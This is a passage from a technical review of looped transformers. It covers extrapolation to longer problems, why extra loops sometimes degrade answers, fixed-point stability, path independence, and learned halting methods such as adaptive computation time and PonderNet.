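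On parity, the looped network was almost always right on strings of more than 40 digits. On addition, and on copying a string of bits, it was still almost perfect at ten digits beyond the training limit, where an ordinary transformer failed. The ordinary transformer had 20 times as many layers as the looped block, so a lack of depth doesn't explain its failure. On addition and copying, a transformer with tied layers and a fixed 20 loops did better than the ordinary one, but worse than the network whose number of loops was matched to the problem. Tying the weights therefore explains only part of the improvement.

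The method assumes an oracle that supplies the right number of loops for every training example, and the main tests used it too. For parity and addition, this number can be found by counting digits, but for most real problems nobody knows it in advance. At test time, Fan and colleagues could instead run many loops and keep the most confident answer. This worked nearly as well as the oracle for addition and copying, but less well for parity.

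The number of loops in training also affects which procedure the network learns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to combine sequences of rearrangements of four objects and output the running result at every position. When a sequence of length n got n loops in training, the network solved exactly one more position per loop. With n/2 loops it solved two per loop, and with n/4 loops it solved four. So the network learned a procedure just fast enough to finish within the loops available. Ordinary transformers learned a parallel method for the same kind of task, much like the repeated doubling that Merrill and Sabharwal describe, but the looped ones worked through the sequence in order.

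This explains why extra loops can help even when the input is no longer than in training. A network with too few loops gets the early positions right but hasn't reached the late ones. In one group of small models trained with about 8 loops on sequences of length 32, average accuracy rose from 69% with 8 loops to 97% with 16, then fell to 78% with 48 because of overthinking.

### Combining facts that were never combined in training

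In all the tasks so far, the input contains everything needed to solve the problem. Kohli and colleagues' network instead has to retrieve facts from its parameters, and it isn't given the number of loops a question needs. Their first experiment tests systematic generalization with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?"

The models learned all 40,000 single facts, which cover 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation, along with 273,600 two-hop questions. The test had nearly 2,000 questions, made only from the 5% of facts that no two-hop training question used. Each looped model ran its four-layer block two, four or eight times in both training and testing.

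A four-layer model without loops failed completely, and so did a model with eight separate layers, which does as much computation as a four-layer block looped twice. Further training didn't help the eight-layer model. All the looped models learned to answer such questions. The two-loop model took about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and the four-loop model took about 2,000. The four-loop model also learned in fewer hours, even though each epoch required more computation.

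The model learned in three stages. It memorized its training questions within about a hundred epochs. Much later, it began to answer new two-hop questions made from facts it had seen in other combinations. It began to answer questions made from the held-out facts only once it was nearly perfect at these, thousands of epochs after memorizing the training set. Researchers call such delayed generalization grokking. An experiment that stopped soon after memorization would have missed it.

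Kohli and colleagues tracked the change by converting the model's hidden states at each layer into predictions. In the first stage, the model gave the right answer although no layer clearly represented the bridge entity, the one that links the two facts (here, John Lennon). In the second, the bridge entity appeared in earlier layers than the answer. In the third, the same sequence appeared for the held-out facts.

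The model with eight separate layers fails because its layers can't share facts. After the model identifies the performer as John Lennon, a later layer must supply the fact that his spouse is Yoko Ono. If that fact often serves as the second step in training questions, training will store it in a late layer. But if the fact only ever appears alone, a single copy in any layer is enough to answer the training questions. If that copy is in an early layer, the model can't use it for the second step, because that layer has already run by the time the model identifies John Lennon.

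Storing the fact in a late layer causes the opposite problem, because the model can't use it in time for the first step. In Kohli and colleagues' eight-layer model, the bridge entity for held-out facts became readable only at about the seventh layer, leaving almost no depth for the second lookup. In a looped model, the second loop passes through the same layers as the first, so one copy of each fact can serve both steps.

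### More hops than in training

The second experiment tests depth extrapolation with questions that chain many more facts together. It uses 200 entities and 10 relations. Training begins with single facts and two-hop questions, and adds questions with one more hop each time the model reaches 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. Training stops when the model can no longer reach that accuracy. The models use either a fixed count of one to eight loops or a count drawn at random between two and eight for each batch.

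When the models ran as many loops as in training, they struggled with questions that had more hops than any they had trained on. Extra loops at test time helped them answer these questions, but only if they had trained with more than four loops. A model trained with six loops learned questions of up to 13 hops and could handle 17 with extra loops. One trained with eight learned up to 16 and could handle 24. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 separate layers learned fewer hops than looped models of equal effective depth, and none of them extrapolated.

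Because the eight-loop model had also trained on longer questions, Kohli and colleagues repeated the comparison with all models limited to 12 hops in training. The six-loop model now reached 14 hops, while the eight-loop model and the model with a varied loop count both reached 19. Varying the loop count helped under the original procedure, where that model learned longer questions in training and so reached longer ones afterwards. It was also less prone to overthinking, although going beyond 15 loops brought no further gains.

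Training with more loops doesn't always extend the range of questions a model can answer beyond those it learned. In further tests with larger blocks and up to 16 training loops, Kohli and colleagues found that the ratio of the longest questions a model could answer to the longest it had learned in training did not rise consistently.

The pace of learning suggests that the model had found a reusable step. With a varied loop count, it needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master questions of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. Another model, already trained on questions of up to 20 hops, exceeded 90% accuracy on 21-hop questions after as few as 50 more training steps on those questions alone.

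Good results on long questions can also be misleading. In an earlier version of the data, models trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80-hop questions. The team then replaced parts of the hidden state with those from another question and found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. Different chains could merge in that data, so the last few relations nearly determined where a long chain ended. To prevent chains with the same relations from merging, the team changed the data so that no relation led from two different entities to the same one. The smaller range of 24 hops comes from this corrected version.

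Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found a similar range on graph reachability. A looped transformer trained on paths of one to five edges, with five to eight loops, was perfect on paths of up to eight edges and no better than chance at ten. A transformer with separate layers got 77% right at six edges and fell to chance at eight. Wider looped models solved most ten-edge problems, so the limit depended on more than the number of loops. Looping mattered less on nested logical expressions such as "not (A and B)", where an ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters scored 97% on expressions deeper than those in training and the looped model scored 95%.

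Small changes to the task or design can also determine whether a looped network extrapolates at all. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), one looped design extrapolated on all six versions of a task that required following links between facts, while another did so on only three.

### One short rule, applied repeatedly

Each of the successful tasks has a short rule that the network can apply repeatedly. In parity, the rule combines one more bit with the running answer, and in addition, it combines the digits and moves the carries. In mazes, it fills in dead ends, in graphs, it moves one edge further, and in multi-hop questions, it looks up the next fact. A larger problem needs more applications of the same rule, and extra loops supply them. Extra loops don't change the rule, so the maze network could solve 99×99 mazes but failed on small ones with circular routes.

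Extra loops helped much less in chess, which has no known rule of this kind. The plain looped network of Bansal and colleagues solved 78.8% of the harder puzzles, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary network, but it did best at 32 loops, only two more than it had trained with. So its advantage came mostly from what it learned by training with tied weights, and very little from running longer. Recall and the progressive loss raised accuracy by about four points, and on still harder puzzles accuracy seemed to reach a limit.

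## Why does running a network for longer sometimes make it worse?

During training, a looped network's answer is usually scored after a limited number of loops, so nothing guarantees that later loops will preserve a correct answer. When extra loops turn a correct answer into a wrong one, researchers call it overthinking. This can happen on problems no harder than those in training, and it can start with the first extra loop.

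In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers to simulate small machines. Each problem starts with a table of rules for how each input symbol changes the machine's state and what the machine outputs. Up to 32 input symbols follow. The network runs one loop per symbol and then gives the last state and output. On 32-symbol problems, it was always right after 32 loops, but it was right only 60.8% of the time after 33 loops and 22.3% after 64.

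The decline can also be slow. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, ran a small looped network called TRM on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% at an effective depth of 468 layers and fell to 58.1% by 1,872 layers. The loss was larger among puzzles that the network had solved fairly early. It no longer had the solution to 19.7% of them 36 updates later (each update runs 26 layers).

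### Fixed points and attraction

A looped network is a dynamical system, which means that one rule keeps turning the current state into the next. The behavior of such systems is easiest to see when the state is a single number x. Take the rule

x → 0.5x + c

with c = 1. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and again approaches 2. The number 2 is a fixed point, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and every loop halves the distance to it.

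The rule x → 1.5x + c, again with c = 1, also has a fixed point, at −2, but each loop multiplies the distance to it by 1.5. Starting from −1.9, the rule gives −1.85, then −1.775, and about 3.8 after ten loops. A state of exactly −2 would stay there, but computers round numbers, and even the smallest rounding error would grow in the same way. So a fixed point is useful only if it is attracting, meaning that nearby states move towards it. For a rule x → ax + c, this requires a to be between −1 and 1.

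The hidden state of a real network contains thousands of numbers, so a matrix called the Jacobian replaces a. It describes how a small change to each number in the state affects every number in the next state. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its characteristic directions. Small errors all die out if the spectral radius at a fixed point is below 1, but they grow in at least one direction if it is above 1.

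A state can therefore seem to settle and then drift away. Suppose errors halve at every loop in most directions but grow by 5% in one. After a few loops the state hardly moves, yet an error of 0.001 in the growing direction reaches 1 after about 140 loops. TRM's hidden state behaved somewhat like this. Within five updates of solving a puzzle, the change per update fell to 3% of the state's size, then rose back to 10% and stayed there. Li and colleagues did not measure the spectral radius, so an unstable direction is only one possible explanation.

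### Why recall and normalization help

The rule x → 0.5x + c is a tiny network with recall if c is the input, supplied again at every loop. Its state x approaches 2c, so different inputs lead to different answers. Without recall, the input would only set the starting value of x, and c would be a constant such as 1. The state would then approach 2 for every input.

Removing recall also makes the network harder to train. Raising the starting value by 1 changes the state after 30 loops by 0.5³⁰, or about a billionth, so the gradient contains almost no information about how the answer should depend on the input. With recall, raising c by 1 changes the final state by 2.

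Real networks have similar problems. Without recall, the input can only select one of several isolated fixed points. Labovich's proof of this resembles counting equations and unknowns. A fixed point must satisfy f(h) = h, which gives one equation for each number in the state, so there are as many equations as unknowns. The solutions are then normally separate points. A continuous range of solutions would require a coincidence that almost any small change to the parameters would destroy.

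Training the network to select between these points is also difficult, whatever the spectral radius. If the radius is below 1, the training signal from the input shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. If it is above 1, the network practically never reaches the fixed point. If it is exactly 1, the network converges slowly, and the training signal for the parameters can become unstable.

Even with recall, the fixed point has to attract nearby states. Outer normalization helps by rescaling the hidden state after each update. In one Sudoku network, Labovich measured an average spectral radius of 0.89. Removing the normalization from the calculation raised it to 3.96 at the same hidden states.

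To test the theory, Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers on easy problems using up to 30 loops, then tested them on hard problems using 500. The chess networks were trained on puzzles rated below 1600 and tested on puzzles rated 1600 to 2000. The Sudoku networks were tested on the 20% of puzzles that require the most backtracking by a standard solving program. The prefix-sum networks were trained on 32 bits and tested on 512. The table shows the percentage of hard problems each design solved in its best setting, averaged over ten training runs.

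| Network | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, no recall | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Looped, recall but no outer normalization | 36.8 | 21.3 | 95.6 |
| Looped, recall and outer normalization | 41.3 | 34.7 | 99.9 |
| 15 separate layers | 40.5 | 0.2 | not compared |

Recall makes the biggest difference, and outer normalization helps most on Sudoku. Without recall, some networks solved up to 95% of new 32-bit strings but none of the 512-bit ones. Labovich argues that a longer string changes the size of the hidden state, and therefore its fixed points, so what the network learned about choosing between them no longer applies. On chess, 15 separate layers did about as well as the best looped network, which fits the small benefit Bansal and colleagues found from extra loops there.

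Choosing the best setting after 500 loops favors networks that don't overthink, and many of the other runs did overthink. Labovich treats attraction and dependence on the input as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

### Reaching the same state from different starts

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) studied a related property, path independence, in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same long-run behavior from any starting state. For example, the rule x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent because it always approaches 1, but x → x + 1 isn't, because its result depends on where it started and how many loops it ran. The long-run behavior can be a fixed point or a limit cycle, in which the network repeats the same sequence of states forever.

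Path independence should help with harder problems because mistakes in early loops don't affect the final result. If the network hasn't finished, it can simply run longer. To measure the property, Anil and colleagues:

1. Ran a network on two problems until its states settled.
2. Swapped the two final states and ran each problem again from the other's final state.
3. Compared the direction of each new final state with that of the original one for the same problem. A score of 1 means that they match.

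One maze network scored 1.00 and solved every 13×13 test maze, while another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. The team then searched for starting states that would make the networks give wrong answers. The low-scoring network's accuracy fell to zero, but the other network still solved every maze.

Higher scores went with better performance on harder problems across many networks, but something else might have caused both. Anil and colleagues therefore retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change the score. Starting half the training examples from random states raised both the score and accuracy, as did varying the number of loops. Penalizing agreement between final states lowered both. Some networks trained from mixed starts with only five layers of computation did badly at that depth but reached perfect accuracy when run for much longer.

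These experiments are better evidence than the correlation alone, although the changes may have had other effects. For example, varying the number of loops also makes a network less likely to count loops.

### A finite window of useful loops

In some networks, extra loops improve results up to a point and then make them worse. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically for a simplified network that must decide which nodes of a graph are connected. After training with three loops on separate four-node paths, the network could solve 16-node paths perfectly with six loops, but not with too few or too many.

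The network's state is a table with a number for every pair of nodes. Each loop triples the distance over which information spreads along the edges. After t loops, the state is

H(t) = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

Here P describes one step of spreading information from each node to its neighbors, and P^(3ᵗ) describes 3ᵗ such steps. E is a table in which every pair has the same value, and the number γ depends on the learned weights. If γ is 1, the network only spreads information, but if γ is below 1, every loop also moves the table closer to E.

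Whenever information hasn't finished spreading by the last training loop, training sets γ slightly below 1, because the graph part of the table still contains errors and shrinking it a little reduces the average squared error. This shrinkage is harmless at the training depth but compounds quickly after it. If the graph part has a weight of 0.99 after three loops, its weight is about 0.75 after six, 0.43 after seven and 0.08 after eight. Unconnected pairs begin to look like connected ones, so the network predicts connections that don't exist. Because this network has no recall, its state approaches E for every graph if it runs long enough, and all information about the input is lost.

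The useful range of loop counts starts when information has had time to cross the test graph and ends when the shrinkage creates false connections. On random graphs of 128 nodes, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they added loops. Networks trained with more loops had wider useful ranges. In the theory, each training loop beyond what the training graphs require roughly triples the number of extra loops guaranteed to be safe.

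More training loops also make the network harder to train. From one starting point, networks with up to four training loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight hardly improved. The proofs assume unlimited training data, a symmetric starting point and attention without softmax, so they don't establish the window for an ordinary transformer.

### Answers that training does not protect

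The networks that simulated small machines had recall, so they lost their answers for another reason. In the basic training method, a ten-symbol problem ran for ten loops, and only the answer at the last position was scored. The networks were therefore trained to produce the correct answer at position 10 after loop 10, but not to keep it there after loop 11.

The computation was exact, but each answer faded soon after it appeared. To test the computation, Zhou and colleagues took the hidden vector at position 8 after loop 8 from one problem and put it into another with the same rules and the same later symbols. If the network relied on this vector, all later answers should match those of the first problem. They matched at all 24 remaining steps in all 237 pairs of problems that could show a difference, in each of ten networks.

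The team fixed most of this with a small change to training, scoring a randomly chosen position in each example instead of the last one. In a 32-symbol problem, that might be position 10, whose answer must stay correct from loop 10 to loop 32. This change raised accuracy after 64 loops from 22.3% to 99.8%. Varying the number of loops during training also helped. Networks that always trained with four extra loops kept 30.0% of their answers at loop 64, compared with 85.6% for networks trained with zero to eight extra loops.

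Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss also varies the number of loops, but it doesn't trace errors back through the early ones. This omission hurt performance in Zhou and colleagues' adaptation. Two of three networks failed to learn 32-symbol problems, and the third learned them but its accuracy fell to 26.6% by loop 96. With the same loop counts and errors traced through every loop, all three networks learned the task and averaged 97.9% accuracy at loop 64. The benefit of the progressive loss may therefore come from the random loop counts, at least on this task.

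Li and colleagues changed the architecture instead. In most looped networks, the newest output completely replaces the old state. Their network, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way:

new state = old state + g × (newest output − old state)

The step size g lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to adjust it according to the output. Once InfiLoop had solved a Sudoku puzzle, its state changed by only about 0.3% per update. In the comparison with TRM, InfiLoop kept every solution for at least 36 updates, and its accuracy rose to 90.9% over the depths where TRM's accuracy fell.

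Even when an answer stays readable, later steps may not be able to use it. Zhou and colleagues froze the hidden vector at each position as soon as the correct answer appeared there. Even in networks that retained their answers well, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each vector four loops later did no harm. A published maze network that never lost a solution once it had found one solved none of 32 mazes with early freezing and all of them with a delay of four loops.

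Extra loops can make a network worse even when its hidden state still contains the right value. *Beyond the Training Horizon* describes a network that follows chains of facts, in which the name of an intermediate entity was still readable in 96.9% of cases after extra loops. But the network could hardly use the name for the next step, where its average score fell from 0.650 to 0.038. The hidden state must therefore hold the right value in a form that the next loop can process.

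### Stable answers that are wrong

A network can also settle on a wrong answer. One of Labovich's Sudoku settings reached an attracting fixed point on four of five easy puzzles but solved 0.0% of the hard ones. The most accurate setting in the comparison, with 37.1% accuracy, reached a fixed point on only two of the five. Five puzzles are too few to estimate how often each network converges, but convergence didn't ensure accuracy.

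Knutson and colleagues compared Bansal and colleagues' maze network with a path-independent one from Anil and colleagues. On mazes like those in training but larger, the path-independent network always reached a fixed point. The other network usually ended up alternating between two states, as it did on 98 of 100 mazes of size 49×49. Yet the alternating network solved every maze up to 99×99, while the path-independent one became less accurate beyond 59×59. Both of the alternating states decode to the correct path, so switching between them doesn't change the answer.

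Path independence also helped little with mazes of a different structure. When the start could have more than one exit, the path-independent network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 94%. This drop was smaller than in Bansal and colleagues' network, but it was still a failure at the training size. Circular routes reduced both networks' accuracy by a similar amount. The variety of the training data mattered more than the design. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on more varied mazes, a network built to find fixed points and one without that requirement generalized about equally well.

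These results are compatible with those of Anil and colleagues, who tested larger mazes and longer strings. The learned procedure still applied to those problems, and the network only had to run it for longer. Filling in dead ends is the wrong procedure for mazes with circular routes. A network that has learned it can be stable, in which case running it longer gives the same wrong answer.

Correct answers on longer problems can also rest on a shortcut, as they did in an early version of Kohli and colleagues' data. In one task in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, the network starts with a number s and applies a series of multipliers x, each time using the rule

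s → (s × x + 1) mod M

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Suppose M is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. They turn s into 10s + 1 and then into 50s + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6. The network can give the right answer without knowing s, and so without carrying out any of the earlier steps. If M is prime, this shortcut doesn't exist, because multiplying by anything other than a multiple of M keeps different values of s different.

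The experiments fit this explanation. One looped design handled longer problems for every composite M tested, but for only one of the three primes, 11. Another succeeded for several composites and no primes. When M was 50, the first design answered long problems correctly, but its hidden states showed few of the early intermediate values and became clear only near the end. The researchers looked for these values by passing hidden states through the network's output layer, so they could have missed values stored in another form.

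### Giving each loop a defined step

When no shortcut exists, small errors accumulate over a long chain. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a network completes 20 steps without error about 82% of the time, but 100 steps about 37% of the time. The networks in *Beyond the Training Horizon* rarely recovered from errors, and their hidden states deteriorated on long problems. In one experiment on chains of facts, accuracy on individual later steps was 5.5%. Replacing the current hidden state with one from a shorter version of the same problem raised that accuracy to 83.6%.

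Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, try to prevent such failures with progress-aligned recurrence. This method trains the network to make its prediction after loop k match the correct intermediate answer after k steps of the problem. It also rescales each token's hidden vector after every loop to the size it had after the first loop, so that vectors can't gradually grow or shrink.

The team adapted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, by looping its middle eight layers. In the main task, the model is given a series of swaps between five boxes and has to work out where each item ends up. After training on at most 32 swaps, the looped model got all five boxes right on 95.5% of 512-swap problems, averaged over six training runs. The same language model, trained to write out every step, got 0.8% right.

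Both parts of the method were necessary in a related task where training used at most 16 moves. Without rescaling, performance broke down at less than twice the training length. With rescaling but only final answers as targets, the best run reached eight times the training length and the others broke down earlier. With both parts, all three runs were at least 99% accurate at 16 times the training length. The method assigns each loop its step in advance, so this is evidence that a network can carry out a known step many times, but not that it would discover the step by itself.

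The resulting network reaches the right answer but doesn't hold it. On 512-move problems, the answer appears at loop 512 and disappears a few loops later. When Wang and colleagues added training loops in which the network had to hold its final answer, accuracy at 16 times the training length fell below 1%. They suggest that the two demands conflict because the same block must change the state at every step and then suddenly stop changing it. Zhou and colleagues' networks did learn to hold their answers, but the team tested them only up to twice the training length. At that length, networks trained on random positions were 82.7% accurate after 96 loops, compared with 93.0% for networks trained with random loop counts. The second group was slightly worse at holding answers to 32-symbol problems, so better retention didn't mean better extrapolation. Wang and colleagues kept their unstable network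 and trained it to signal when it had finished.

Progress-aligned recurrence needs correct intermediate answers for training. If these aren't available, the network's own answers to shortened versions of a problem can replace them. The best setup of this kind reached 85% accuracy at 16 times the training length. Results vary widely between training runs on larger models. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the best run was perfect at 16 times the training length, but the average was 80.7%. The method did not help with graph reachability, where it worked only up to 2.6 times the training length, compared with 3.3 times for training on the final answer alone. A search through a graph can spread along many paths at once, so there is no single correct intermediate answer to assign to each loop.

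## Can a network learn how long to compute?

Networks can learn to run more loops on harder inputs, and on simple tasks they do so without labels for difficulty. But this doesn't reliably help with problems beyond their training range, and simple stopping rules that need no training often work about as well. A learned stopping rule also affects training, because it usually determines which loops' answers count towards the loss.

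### Adding up halting values

Graves's method, adaptive computation time, adds one extra output to the network, called the halting unit. After each step n, it turns the hidden state sₙ into a number between 0 and 1:

hₙ = σ(W sₙ + b)

Here W and b are learned parameters, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 0.99. (A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so with a threshold of 1 the network could never stop after a single step.) The output is a weighted average of the answers from all the steps:

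y = h₁y₁ + … + hₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁ + R yₙ, with n = N

The remainder R is whatever makes the weights add up to 1. Averaging lets gradient descent adjust the halting values smoothly, which it couldn't do if the network picked one step.

Without a cost for time, the network would tend to run for as long as possible. Graves therefore adds a ponder cost, N + R, to the training objective:

loss = prediction error + τ × (N + R)

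Gradient descent can't reduce N directly because N changes only in whole steps. Instead, it reduces R by raising the earlier halting values until their total reaches the threshold a step sooner.

Graves tested this on parity, giving a small network up to 64 bits at once. Without adaptive computation, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With time penalties τ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. However, networks with the same low penalty took very different numbers of steps, and results depended heavily on τ, which has no obvious right value.

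Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as the chance of stopping at that step. The networks learned to run many steps while keeping this penalty small. Suppose the halting values are 0.98 at step 1, 0 at steps 2 to 9, and 0.9 at step 10. The total passes 0.99 only at step 10, so the network runs for ten steps, but the expected number is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.16. The tenth answer has a weight of only 0.018 in the average, but the networks compensated by making the numbers in their last answer much larger than those in the first.

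### A chance of stopping at each step

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed what the halting value means. Their λₙ is the chance of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall chance of stopping at step n is then

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

and the last allowed step takes whatever probability is left. The table applies both methods to a network whose halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, with a limit of four steps.

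| Step | Halting value | Weight in Graves's average | PonderNet's chance of stopping here | Chance of having stopped by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 | 0.811 |
| 4 | not needed | not run | 0.189 | 1 |

In Graves's method, the total reaches 1.1 at step 3, so the network stops there with a remainder of 0.6 and a ponder cost of 3.6. In PonderNet, the network would still have a 19% chance of continuing to step 4.

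PonderNet also averages the errors instead of the answers. If the right output is 5 and two equally weighted steps give 0 and 10, Graves's average is exactly right, although neither answer is. PonderNet scores each answer separately, so it penalizes both. Its full objective is

loss = Σ pₙ × (error at step n) + β × KL(p, prior)

where KL measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a target distribution, the prior. The prior is geometric, which means that it has the same chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is 0.25, the prior takes four steps on average. This is easier to choose than τ because it corresponds to a number of steps.

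Zhu and colleagues use the same stopping formula in the exit gate of their Ouro language models, which run up to four loops for most of their training. At test time, the model stops once the probability of having stopped by the current loop exceeds a threshold q. With the values in the table, it would stop at loop 3 if q were 0.5 and run all four loops if q were 0.9. Developers can therefore trade accuracy for speed without retraining the model.

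Zhu and colleagues had to prevent the gate from always choosing the last loop. Later loops usually predict text slightly better, so training shifts probability towards them. Their answers then count for more in the loss and improve further, which attracts still more probability. To counter this, the objective rewards entropy, which is highest when all loops are equally likely:

loss = Σ pₜ × (error at loop t) − β × entropy(p)

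This is equivalent to PonderNet's objective with a uniform prior over which loop to stop at, so the prior doesn't bias the gate toward stopping early.

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. They measure the reduction in error from each extra loop, I, and train the gate to continue with probability σ(50 × (I − 0.005)). A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of about 0.99. But when a loop brings no improvement, I is 0 and the target is still about 0.44, so the gate never learns to stop with near certainty. The stopping point therefore also depends on the threshold q.

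### Stopping when the state settles

A network can also do without a gate and stop when another loop barely changes anything. One such rule compares successive hidden states:

stop at loop t if ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ < ε

where the bars stand for the size of the difference. Other rules compare successive predictions, or stop once the network is confident enough in its current one.

Zhu and colleagues compared these approaches on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate scored about 64% after ordinary training and 66% after the second stage. Running all four loops gave 67.35%. At 2 to 3 loops, stopping when the hidden state settled scored within one or two points of the best gate, so most of the benefit in this model did not require a learned gate.

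This rule can fail when the state doesn't settle, or settles too soon. The maze network that alternates between two correct states would never meet the test. Another network may predict "no path" everywhere for the first few steps, a prediction that is stable but wrong.

### Longer curves and larger mazes

*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether learned halting carries over to harder images. Banino and colleagues had reported that PonderNet succeeds on harder inputs where ordinary networks fail, but only for the parity task. Veerabadran and colleagues combined Graves's method with several recurrent image networks. The best of these, LocRNN, uses ideas from models of how neighboring cells in the visual cortex affect one another.

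In the PathFinder task, each image contains two long dashed curves and two discs, and the network must determine whether both discs lie on the same curve. After training on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments, LocRNN scored 92.9% on curves of 21 segments and 85.8% on curves of 24, where guessing gives 50%. It also trained on 9×9 and 15×15 mazes, then solved 86.8% of 19×19 mazes and 50.0% of 25×25 ones. It ran longer on harder inputs, typically taking 4 to 6 steps for the shortest curves and up to 9 for the longest. Training on PathFinder allowed 12 steps, so the longer runs on that task stayed within the range allowed in training.

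Learned halting alone was not enough. A simpler tied-weight network with the same halting method did no better than chance on PathFinder and solved no mazes, even at the training difficulty. Veerabadran and colleagues also tested a different recurrent network with a rule that stops it when its state settles. It scored 89.65% on curves of the training lengths but only 50% on longer ones. On 19×19 mazes, the same rule raised that network's accuracy to 50.3%, from 16.2% with a constant number of steps. This network differs from LocRNN in both architecture and stopping rule, so comparing them doesn't show how much of LocRNN's lead comes from learned halting.

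### The luck of the training run

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) varied only the stopping rule used to train a looped transformer. They trained on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits, tested on 20 to 60 digits, and repeated each setup 32 times.

Their learned rule, RL-Halting, uses PonderNet's stopping probabilities but trains them differently. For each example, it samples one loop from these probabilities and scores only the answer at that loop. If the error is lower than usual, training makes that stopping point more likely. The table compares this with always using 20 loops, Fan and colleagues' method of one loop per digit, and randomly changing that count by up to five loops. "Best loop" uses the correct answer to pick the best loop for each problem, so it shows whether the network ever reaches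 the answer. "Own rule" uses the loop each method would choose in practice.

| Loops in training | Accuracy at best loop | Accuracy with own rule | Standard deviation between runs (best loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, plus or minus 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

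Networks with a set number of loops all learned sums of the training lengths, but some also handled much longer sums while others failed soon after 20 digits. Fixing either the starting parameters or the order of the training data didn't remove this variation. One good run is therefore weak evidence of how a method usually behaves, which is a reason for caution about many earlier results on looped networks.

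Learned stopping was more accurate and more consistent on addition. It also did better at checking nested brackets and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence. But it was consistently worse at copying a sequence, getting 41.3% right compared with 54.4% for the randomly varied loop count. Low variation between runs can mean that they have all settled on the same poor procedure.

Drawing the loop at random may not matter much. When Kuo and colleagues instead scored the answers at all the loops near the digit count, the standard deviation fell to 3.9 points, although accuracy also fell slightly, to 27.6%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that answers last longer if training scores them at several loops. A PonderNet-style version also scores many loops, weighting them by learned stopping probabilities, but it did badly on addition. Its accuracy at the best loop was 29.4%, and its standard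 deviation was 15.1 points.

### Later digits at later loops

PonderNet's objective did better in Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*. They trained one-layer looped transformers on decimal addition, with the lowest digit first and no information about each digit's position. The model writes its answer one digit at a time and can use a different number of loops for each. A model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits stayed above 99% accuracy up to 34 digits, and one trained on up to 40 digits did so up to 72.

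Ibrahimli and colleagues then checked at which loop each digit of the answer became readable. The probability of the correct digit usually rose suddenly, at a later loop for each successive digit. The hidden state changed most around the same loop, and the chance of stopping rose just afterwards. So the gate's output followed the progress of the calculation, even at lengths beyond those used in training.

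The purpose of the loops is less clear. The model writes the lowest digit first, so later digits shouldn't need more arithmetic than earlier ones. It may use the extra loops to find the right column. A digit's position could be read from the hidden state only around the loop at which the digit settled, and sums with long chains of carries were about as accurate as others until close to the point of failure.

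A comparison model that always ran 40 loops learned the training lengths but did much worse on longer sums. This suggests that learned halting helped, but Ibrahimli and colleagues trained that model only once. Kuo and colleagues' fixed-loop networks varied so much that the comparison model's poor results on longer sums could be due to chance. The 34- and 72-digit results also come from one trained model each.

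### Does more depth go to harder problems?

In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) used tasks whose difficulty they could control, including the nested arithmetic modulo 23 that Zhu and colleagues used. One version of their model sets the number of loops for each token before looping starts, and another determines after every loop whether to continue. Both versions ran more loops on harder problems. Early in training they used nearly all the available loops, and they used fewer only after they had learned the task.

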